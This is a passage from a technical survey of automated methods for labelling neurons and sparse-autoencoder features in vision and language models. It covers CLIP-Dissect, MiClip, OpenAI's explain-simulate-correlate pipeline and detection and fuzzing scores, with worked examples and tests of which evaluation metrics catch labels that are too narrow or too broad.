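MILAN needs human descriptions, and it does worse on images unlike those it was trained on. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs neither human descriptions nor pixel labels because it uses CLIP, which can already compare any picture with any phrase. The user supplies a set of unlabelled images and a list of concepts, such as the 20,000 most common English words.

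Each entry of a matrix P is the inner product of CLIP's vectors for one image and one concept. P has one row per image and one column per concept, so each column shows how strongly a concept is present in each image. The method then records the unit's average activation on each image, which gives a list as long as a column, and labels the unit with the concept whose column best matches this list.

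Everything then depends on how one measures a match. Cosine similarity, the obvious choice, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the images that barely activate the unit. The rule that worked best, SoftWPMI, builds on the same idea as MILAN's. It first converts each row of P into probabilities,

p(t | x) = exp(10 · P(x, t)) / the sum of exp(10 · P(x, s)) over all concepts s.

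Each image also gets a weight w(x), the chance that it belongs among the unit's true examples. The weight falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth and is zero for all others. The score of concept t is

Σₓ log[1 + w(x) · (p(t | x) − 1)] − log p(t).

An image with weight 0 adds log 1, which is 0, and an image with weight 1 adds log p(t | x). To estimate p(t), the method multiplies the bracketed terms together for each unit in the layer and averages the products. This lowers the score of a concept that fits the images that most activate every unit.

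Here is a made-up unit that detects stripes, with five images and three concepts. The last two columns list the values for stripes, zebra and picture, in that order.

| Image | Unit's activation | Similarity in P | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 6 | 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 |
| striped shirt | 5 | 0.35, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.77, 0.06, 0.17 |
| horse | 3 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.55 |
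| lawn | 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 |
| cup | 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 |

Because there are so few images, only the top two count as examples, with weights 0.998 and 0.97. For stripes, the bracketed terms are 0.233 and 0.773, and their product is 0.180. The fourth column below gives assumed averages over the layer's other units.

| Concept | Cosine similarity | Product for this unit | Layer average | SoftWPMI score |
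|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.05 | 1.28 |
| zebra | 0.89 | 0.0573 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| picture | 0.95 | 0.0278 | 0.10 | −1.28 |

The unit is moderately active on all five images, so cosine similarity picks "picture", a word that fits them all equally. SoftWPMI leaves out the three images with the lowest activation and picks "stripes".

Replacing the shirt with a second photograph of a zebra, while keeping the layer averages the same, raises the score for "zebra" to 3.00 and lowers the score for "stripes" to 0.17. The label is now wrong, although the unit has not changed. Oikarinen and Weng report errors of this kind in the first layer of ResNet-152. Their method labelled one unit "zebra" when it was probably detecting stripes, and another "underwater" when it was probably detecting blue. It also gave a unit that responds to white backgrounds a label that did not refer to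 the background.

Each unit in the last layer of a classifier stands for one category, so its correct label is the category's name. Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, using those category names as the list of possible labels. The method assigned exactly the right name to 95% of the units, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. Accuracy fell to 46.2% when the probing dataset was CIFAR-100, a set of small images from different categories.

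Even with CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs, the method found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units. Pixel labels could not have done this. CLIP's similarities come in degrees, so a picture of another animal can look slightly more like one breed than another.

Labelling all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 took 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. This speed makes it practical to relabel a network with a different word list or set of images.

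Hidden layers are harder. Two evaluators compared labels with the ten most activating images for 500 randomly chosen units, and the labels scored 65.5% on average. Ten images also show only a small part of what activates a unit. Oikarinen and Weng checked less activating images for some of the units that were easiest to interpret. The labels still suited the top 0.1% of images, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to the labels.

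### Generated images as a second opinion

A list of single words omits many of the things that middle-layer units respond to. Averaging a unit's grid into one number also hides where in the picture the unit was active. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with a pipeline called Describe-and-Dissect.

The method adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, so that a small detail can fill a whole picture. An image captioning model, BLIP, describes each of the images that activate the unit most, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes five labels for what the captions share. An image generator then makes ten new pictures for each label. The pipeline runs all 50 pictures through the original network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the unit.

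To choose a label, the method takes each candidate's five highest-ranked pictures and averages the squares of their ranks. Lower averages are better, so a candidate whose best pictures rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 (an average of 20.6) scores better on this measure than one whose best pictures rank 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 (56.4). The final score combines each candidate's place in this ranking with how closely its pictures resemble the unit's original top images.

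The new pictures matter because nobody selected them for activating the unit. Suppose a unit's top photographs all show sharks in blue water. If the unit responds to the blue, pictures generated for "blue water" should activate it about as strongly as those for "swimming shark". But this comparison only helps if "blue water" is among the five candidates, and an image generator will usually put sharks in water too.

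Paid raters saw a ResNet-50 unit's ten top images and four labels. They gave Describe-and-Dissect an average of 4.15 out of 5, ahead of CLIP-Dissect at 3.67, MILAN at 3.21 and Network Dissection at 3.14. Most of Describe-and-Dissect's score seems to come from the captions and their summary, since adding the generated pictures raised the average only from 3.84 to 3.97 in a smaller study. But these ratings may understate the pictures' value, because a rater who sees only the top images can't tell whether a label has ruled out the blue water.

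Bai and colleagues also considered checking labels for hidden units against MILAN's human descriptions. They dropped the idea after finding that the single word "depictions", applied to every unit, matched the descriptions better than any method's labels did.

### Naming a unit without its top images

All of these methods assume that a larger activation means more of the concept. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this the activation-magnitude assumption and reject it because a negative activation can also push a network towards a category, and a large activation may have little effect on the output. They also object that labels based only on inputs are least reliable when the network makes a mistake, because what it computes then no longer matches what is in the picture.

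Their method, MiClip, learns a matrix W that carries a layer's whole activation vector into CLIP's space. If the layer has activations a₁, a₂ and so on, and wᵢ is the i-th column of W, then

W·a = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Training uses 100,000 ImageNet photographs. For each one, it adjusts W so that the result points towards CLIP's vectors for the photograph and for the category the network predicted, even if the prediction was wrong. It also pushes the result away from the vectors of other photographs and predictions in the same batch. Once W is fixed, column wᵢ gives each unit's position in CLIP's space, and the unit's label is the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the method maps the feature's dictionary direction instead.

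So the method doesn't require choosing which images are a unit's best examples. But the formula still makes a weaker form of the assumption, since doubling a unit's activation doubles its contribution to the sum.

MiClip names every last-layer unit of ResNet-50 correctly, compared with 95.6% for CLIP-Dissect in the same test. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because MiClip trains on the network's predictions, and each prediction is by definition the last-layer unit with the highest activation. Looking up which unit is most active on average for each category already gets 99.4%.

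The interventions are more informative. For each ImageNet category, Shi and colleagues picked the five units that a method matched most closely to it, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. If the units support the category, doubling should raise accuracy and zeroing should lower it. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with doubling first.

| Method | ResNet-50 neurons | Vision transformer neurons | Vision transformer SAE features |
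|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | +0.78, −2.95 | +0.35, −0.37 | +1.12, −4.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect | +3.05, −12.31 | +0.19, −0.04 | +5.04, −27.78 |
| MiClip | +5.32, −17.24 | +0.18, −0.04 | +5.57, −32.04 |

In ResNet-50, MiClip picks more influential neurons than the other two methods do. In the vision transformer, the five neurons each method picks have almost no effect. Switching from neurons to SAE features makes far more difference in the transformer than switching from CLIP-Dissect to MiClip.

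Shi and colleagues also trained versions of MiClip on only one of the two targets. On ImageNet, the version that used only the network's predictions did slightly better than the full method in both networks. On texture categories not used in training, with CLIP itself as the network under study, the version that used only the photographs did best. The full method is a compromise between the two, and all three versions depend on how well CLIP covers the concepts.

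### Which images to show, and how

A researcher can skip the matching by showing a multimodal language model some images and asking what they have in common. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on how the researcher asks. They gave GPT-4.1 some images that activated an SAE feature and others that didn't, and asked for a short label. The model then judged whether the label applied to each image in a new set. They scored these judgments with F1, which combines the share of the model's yes answers that were right with the share of activating images it identified. Guessing scores about 50%.

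The tests used computer-generated faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite photographs. Using 24 active images instead of one raised the score from 48.2% to 60.9% on faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% on tissue, and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images.

No other choice was best for every kind of image. For faces, arranging the active images in one grid and the inactive ones in another, with instructions to compare the two groups, scored 59.9%, against 56.1% for separate images. For tissue and satellite images, separate images scored just under two points higher than grids. Meissen and colleagues think grids worked better for faces because the faces are all aligned in the same way, which makes them easy to compare in a grid.

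The usual practice of showing only the most activating images turned out to be a poor choice. On satellite images, the most extreme examples scored 65.0%, while a random selection from the upper half of the active images scored 71.2%. Tissue images showed a similar gap. One tissue feature seemed to track pale staining, but its strongest activations came from empty slides, which are pale but poor examples of staining. Face images had few such oddities, and showing the top fifth worked well for them.

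The inactive images can rule out things that merely accompany the concept. Ideally, each one would match an active image in everything except the concept. Meissen and colleagues tried to make such pairs by moving an image's activation vector up or down along the feature's direction and having a generative model turn the results back into pictures, called counterfactual images.

| Inactive images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
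|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| most similar real images | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| counterfactual | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Counterfactuals helped only with faces, where it is clear what the image should look like without a feature such as glasses. Nobody can say what a satellite photograph of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, the gain depended on which model wrote the labels. When the smaller Qwen3-VL replaced GPT-4.1, counterfactuals scored 64.7%, below the 66.9% for random images. Generating counterfactuals also takes a lot of computation, since the decoder for one dataset took three and a half days to train on four graphics processors.

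Real images chosen for their similarity did worse than no inactive images at all. Meissen and colleagues take this as a sign that photographs that differ in only one respect are rare.

### A label for the wrong thing

That rarity is a problem for every method that matches words to active images. If stripes and zebras nearly always appear together in the probing dataset, both words fit the unit's activations, and we can't tell from the data whether the unit responds to stripes or to zebras.

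Testing the label on new images does not remove the problem if they come from the same source. Meissen and colleagues work this out for their own score. Suppose a unit tracks its true concept with an F1 of φ, and a share c of the images with the true concept also fit the label, and vice versa. If the unit's errors have nothing to do with the overlap between the two, the label's score is roughly

F1 ≈ c · φ.

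If a unit tracks stripes with an F1 of 0.95 in a dataset where c is 0.85, the label "zebra" scores about 0.81. The label could score the same for a less reliable unit that does track zebras. Their results include a similar error, in which a known "dark hair" direction got the close but wrong label "visible natural hair (no head coverings)".

A label can also fit the images that activate a unit but have no bearing on what the network does. Bai and colleagues applied Describe-and-Dissect to a network that sorts satellite images into ten types of land. The most common label in one late layer was "fishing", which was given to 42% of the units. When they deleted all of those units, accuracy did not change for any of the ten types. The probing dataset included ordinary photographs as well as satellite images, which may explain the label.

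## Naming a language unit from the text that activates it

A unit in a language model has a value at every token, so researchers can check a label word by word instead of picture by picture. The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. The project's low scores helped turn the field away from neurons, but later methods still follow its outline.

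### Explain, simulate, correlate

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activation and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation. GPT-4, called the explainer in this role, replied with a short description.

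A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received the description and new excerpts without activations. It estimated the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each estimate was the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability the simulator gave each one. If it gave 0 a probability of 60% and 10 a probability of 40%, the estimate was 4.

The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the predicted ones pₜ:

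r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Here is a made-up neuron on a sentence of six tokens, with predictions from two possible labels.

| | The | shop | closes | early | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

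The true activations average 2. They differ from that average by −2, −2, −2, 0, −2 and 8, and the squares of these differences add up to 80. For "days of the week", the predictions differ from their average by −1 five times and by 5 once, and the squares add up to 30. Multiplying the two sets of differences token by token and adding the results gives 48, so the score is 48/√(80 × 30), or 0.98. For "words about time", the products also add up to 48, but the squares of the predictions' differences add up to 48 instead of 30, so the score drops to 0.77.

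Predicting 6 for "Friday" instead of 10 does not lower the better label's score, because correlation does not depend on scale. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) explains that the real score is a single correlation over the tokens of all the excerpts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that there were ten excerpts per neuron, five of the most activating and five random ones, a mixture that seldom reveals when a label is too broad.

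OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, though most of these neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores were lower for deeper layers and larger subject models. They were higher with larger explainer models, but GPT-4 still wrote worse descriptions than people did.

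A low score could mean that the description is bad, that the simulator is weak, or that no short description exists. One experiment by Bills and colleagues helps distinguish these causes. They had GPT-4 describe a random direction in layer 10 and simulate its activations, then adjusted the direction so that its true activations correlated better with the predictions, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. So GPT-4 could describe and simulate some units well, and much of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves. But the experiment changes the unit to fit the description, and the model may not use the resulting direction.

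### Cheaper questions for the judge

Part of the cost came from presenting the excerpts as a list of token and activation pairs, which took 2,338 tokens per prompt on average. Lee and colleagues instead gave the explainer the plain text followed by the most activating words, which took 959. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, this raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference to the score, so the shorter prompt only saved money.

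Scoring takes more compute than writing the descriptions, because the simulator has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. They were describing SAE features, which are zero on almost all tokens. Whether such a feature is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation, so they wanted an explanation to work as a classifier, separating text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

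In detection, the judge (another language model) receives the explanation and five short texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text that fits the explanation and 0 for each that doesn't. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether all of them fit the explanation. In correct items, the marked tokens are ones where the feature is active. Implementations construct the incorrect items differently. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes fuzzing as a test within texts that activate the feature, whereas the items Chen examined put the false marks in texts where the feature is inactive. Chen also found that someone can work out the answer from the marks without reading the explanation.

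The prompts include a sample explanation, "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A text about the tight end Rob Gronkowski fits it, but a sentence about offensive line coaches with the words "about" and "men" marked does not. The sample answers also show that a loose explanation leaves much to the judge's interpretation. The answer for detection rejects a text about a defensive end, while the answer for fuzzing accepts a mark on the word "end" in "Defensive end".

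Researchers often summarize the judge's answers with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items it accepts and the share of incorrect items it rejects. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each.

| Method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
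| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the judge model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, and providers of the leading closed models did not offer these. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

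Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation but measure something slightly different. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing is closer because it and simulation both mostly depend on picking out the right tokens, while detection depends on recognizing the right kind of text. For example, the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since the judge could confirm that a marked "is" was such a verb, but 0.43 on detection, since many texts contain one. Another explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which part of the address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

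### Strongest examples or the whole range

Bills and colleagues showed the explainer only the most activating excerpts. Paulo and colleagues compared this with drawing examples from the whole range of activations, and tested both kinds of explanation on texts from each tenth of that range. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better for ruling out texts that did not activate the unit, but they missed many weaker activations. Explanations based on the whole range scored higher on average.

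For one feature, the strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and led to a wider explanation that scored 0.95 and 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. Given a sample from the whole range, the explainer wrote something vague about words near prepositions and articles, and this explanation scored 0.57 and 0.54.

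The strongest examples can make an explanation too narrow because they tend to resemble each other more than the rest do. They can also make it too broad because they include no near misses. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for SAE features. One feature was labeled "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it responded to "can't" and had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". A list of texts that activate the feature doesn't show that "won't" fails to activate it, so the explainer has to guess how far to generalize.

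### Choosing among many guesses

An explainer can also generate several descriptions and keep the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, did this for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treated positive and negative activations separately. One neuron, for example, had strong positive activations on the East Coast of the United States and strong negative ones on the West Coast. For each sign of each neuron, the explainer generated 25 descriptions from different sets of examples, and a simulator scored them.

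The guesses vary widely in quality. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while two of the others vaguely mentioned technical terms or information.

Scoring this many guesses with GPT-4 would have been far too expensive, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. They also fine-tuned small explainer models on the descriptions that scored highest with this simulator. The procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for all the neurons in the model being described. Its descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by people. Part of that lead probably comes from the selection, which favors wording that suits the simulator.

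### Several meanings for one unit

A single description fits a polysemantic unit only if it is a list or is vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that the OpenAI project had called possibly monosemantic, the descriptions were about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

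To score a description, PRISM has a language model write texts about the concept and estimates how often such a text activates the unit more than an ordinary text does, with 0.5 as chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions from the OpenAI project. However, taking the best of five raises the score even if none of the descriptions is very good. The average PRISM description scored 0.65, and so did the best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons. The gain over those random descriptions, from 0.65 to 0.85, is therefore a fairer measure of what the method adds. On SAE features, PRISM added little or nothing over a method with one description per feature.

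In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split the explanation instead of the excerpts. A language model writes a broad account of everything the excerpts might have in common. It then breaks the account into separate conditions, groups those that mean the same, and revises one explanation per group. In each round of revision, the model is given its earlier attempts and their scores, and proposes a more exact wording. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the correlation with true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, and the gains levelled off after five rounds. This comparison keeps the number of meanings fixed, so it is evidence that revision helps, but it doesn't test whether neurons really have that many meanings.

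### Revising a label against counterexamples

A counterexample shows the explainer what is wrong with its explanation, while a score shows only that something is wrong. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanations after seeing the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random text would hardly ever contain "2001", but a model looking for counterexamples can write a sentence that includes it.

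Han and colleagues built their method around such tests. GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature and writes a text that should activate it if a given explanation is right. GPT-5 then runs the text through the network and accepts, rejects or rewrites the explanation, or tries another text. This is how they narrowed "n't" to "can't". They also found that a feature for locks in computer code, which keep parallel processes from interfering with each other, stayed inactive on a sentence about a door lock.

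They compared their explanations with ones that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass, using ten features in each of four layers in three models. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from the explanation activates the feature, rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in that layer but did not rise in one layer of Qwen3-4B. Part of the gain in generative accuracy is expected, because the method keeps explanations whose test texts activate the feature.

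He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) used the same kind of test to train a model to explain a feature from its dictionary direction, without example texts. They first fine-tuned this explainer on Neuronpedia's labels. It then wrote several explanations for each new feature. Another model wrote texts from each explanation, and the explanation's score was the feature's highest activation on those texts. Further training made the explainer more likely to write the highest-scoring explanation and less likely to write a plausible one that scored clearly lower. They repeated the scoring and training with explanations from the improved explainer.

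In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained explainer reached a generative accuracy of 46.1%, compared with 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38.9% for GPT-5 and 21.0% for Neuronpedia's default labels. It also led in the other five layers tested, across three models. For one feature, the default label referred to coding and web development, and a text written from it produced an activation of 0. The trained explainer's explanation specified the programming language Dart and several parts of its libraries, and a text written from that explanation produced an activation of 135.5, above the previous maximum of 80.6. However, scoring by the highest activation can favor explanations that list strong triggers but omit weaker ones.

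Other trained explainers have had mixed results. The explainer in *Activation Oracles* (2025) described features better after training on about 45,000 feature explanations, but it did not surpass GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports explainers whose explanations can get higher simulation scores than the reference labels, which averaged only 0.43.

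### Predicting a unit without knowing its job

A high score on new excerpts means that the label predicts activations on similar text. The choice of text also affects which features get a label. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features in its larger dictionaries were never active. With text closer to the dictionaries' training data, the share was 1%. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation.

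In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that such labels also don't describe what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or count sentences. Its activations would look the same in both cases, and "full stops" would be a good label for either.

Bills and colleagues also devised a score based on the model's output. They replaced a neuron's true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, compared with the change from using the neuron's average activation. They relied mostly on correlation because this test took a lot of compute and the two scores agreed reasonably well. But a perfect result would only mean that the predictions are good enough to preserve the neuron's effect on the output,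 and it wouldn't identify that effect.

Sometimes a unit's effect is easier to describe than its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection, so a researcher who looked only at inputs might conclude it has no clear meaning.

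## Checks against known answers and human raters

Most of the methods above come with their own score, and these scores can disagree badly, as those from fuzzing and simulation sometimes do. To find out which scores to trust, researchers test them on units whose correct label they already know, or deliberately make a good label worse and check that its score falls. They can also ask human raters, though the results depend heavily on what the raters have to judge.

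### Two lists and a metric

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in one framework, NeuronEval. Each method compares two lists of numbers, usually with one entry per image, pixel or token. The activation vector a holds the unit's activations, and the concept vector c records how strongly the labelled concept is present, from 0 to 1. A metric turns the two lists into a single score.

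Methods that look unrelated can differ only in where they get the concept vector and which metric they use. Network Dissection takes the concept vector from labelled pixels and uses intersection over union as its metric. OpenAI's simulation score takes the concept vector from a language model's predictions and uses correlation. Crowd workers can also supply a concept vector, where each entry is the share of workers who saw the concept in a given image.

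Many metrics need yes-or-no values. Let A be the set of inputs on which the unit is highly active, such as its top 5%, and C the set of inputs that contain the concept. Then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|,

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|,

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the concept as the ground truth and the unit as its detector. Correlation has the same formula as the simulation score and can use the original numbers.

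In an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so its correct label is "pet". The table gives the scores of four possible labels, with correlation added.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
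| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Only IoU and correlation single out "pet". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because all six pictures contain one, but adding a seventh picture, of a tree, would make it 0.35.

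### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. The missing-labels test randomly changes half of the 1s in a good label's concept vector to 0s. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test randomly changes 0s to 1s until there are twice as many 1s, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

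They ran the tests on hidden and last-layer units of vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table shows the share of real units whose score fell, for 10 of the 18 metrics they compared.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
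| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. AUC is the chance that a random input that activates the unit has a higher concept value than a random input that doesn't. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different cut-offs for counting the concept as present. F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

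Only the last five metrics in the table pass both tests. Recall never falls in the extra-labels test, because adding labels cannot shrink |A ∩ C| or change |A|. Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 50 of 50,000 images, exactly those that contain its concept. Deleting half of the labels creates 25 errors, which lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, while IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71. Sparse autoencoder features are rarely active by design, so a metric's insensitivity to rare concepts matters most for them.

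The results were almost identical when Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random additions with real broader categories, which may seem more like the mistakes that a labelling method makes. Their one reservation about cosine similarity is that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it a great deal.

Even correlation fails when researchers compute it on a top-and-random sample, which is half strongly activating inputs and half random ones. OpenAI's simulation scores use this kind of sample, and Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs of each type. Suppose a unit is active on 0.2% of inputs. A label that applies to twice as many inputs as it should will be wrong on about 0.2% of the remaining inputs, so the 25 random inputs will include one of these errors only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of samples, the overly broad label gets the same score as the correct one.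 This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's best-scoring explanations did much worse on F1.

Scores based on generated examples have the opposite weakness. The concept vector is 1 for texts or images that a model made to fit the label and 0 for everything else, although some of the ordinary inputs will contain the concept too. The metrics people use with generated examples tolerate these errors, but for the same reason they seldom penalise a label that is too narrow. PRISM's score for language units is of this type. One remedy, used by Huang and colleagues, is to measure precision on generated examples and recall on existing ones, then combine them into F1.

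### Ranking the right label first

A metric can pass both tests and still score a wrong label higher than the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore also tested metrics on units whose function they knew, mostly last-layer units that each stand for one category. They scored every unit against every label on a list and ranked all the pairs. Their summary measure, meta-AUPRC, is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guesses.

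Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall reached only 0.67. Correlation on top-and-random samples fell to 0.66, though some of that drop may come from using just 50 inputs. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, despite failing the missing-labels test. Most wrong labels for a last-layer unit are probably unrelated categories, and a metric can reject "truck" for a goldfish unit even if it cannot separate "goldfish" from "fish".

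Last-layer units may also be unusually easy to name, because training pushes each of them towards a category that already has a name, which it doesn't do for hidden units. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, works much better on last layers than on hidden ones. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on their ranking. They are more confident about the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, since rare concepts cause the same arithmetic problem in any layer.

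Having people write reference descriptions for hidden units would not solve the problem, because a polysemantic unit, or one that responds to a graphic pattern with no common name, may have no single correct description. Oikarinen and colleagues think it is better to measure how well a label matches the unit's activations than how closely it resembles a reference description.

### What crowd workers are asked

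Crowd workers usually look at the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a label fits them. The share of images that fit is |A ∩ C| / |A|, which is recall. Raters would all accept the broader label "animal" for the pets unit. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels and the ratings that put Describe-and-Dissect ahead of CLIP-Dissect were roughly of this kind. This method takes little work because images outside the top group don't affect the score, so raters don't have to look at them.

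In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had workers label images from the whole range of activations to estimate correlation. Labelling all 50,000 images in their probing dataset would cost about $600 for each unit-label pair. A small random sample costs little but is nearly useless for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will miss all of them 84% of the time.

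Their solution is to show workers the informative images more often and then correct for having done so. SigLIP, a model that compares images with text, first estimates where the concept is present. In four-fifths of the draws, an image's chance of selection is proportional to

|activation × SigLIP's estimate|,

after both lists have been shifted to a mean of 0 and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The remaining draws are uniform. Each answer then gets the weight p/q, where p is the image's chance of selection in a uniform draw and q is its actual chance. An image that is 20 times as likely to appear counts one-twentieth as much. Top-and-random sampling lacks this correction.

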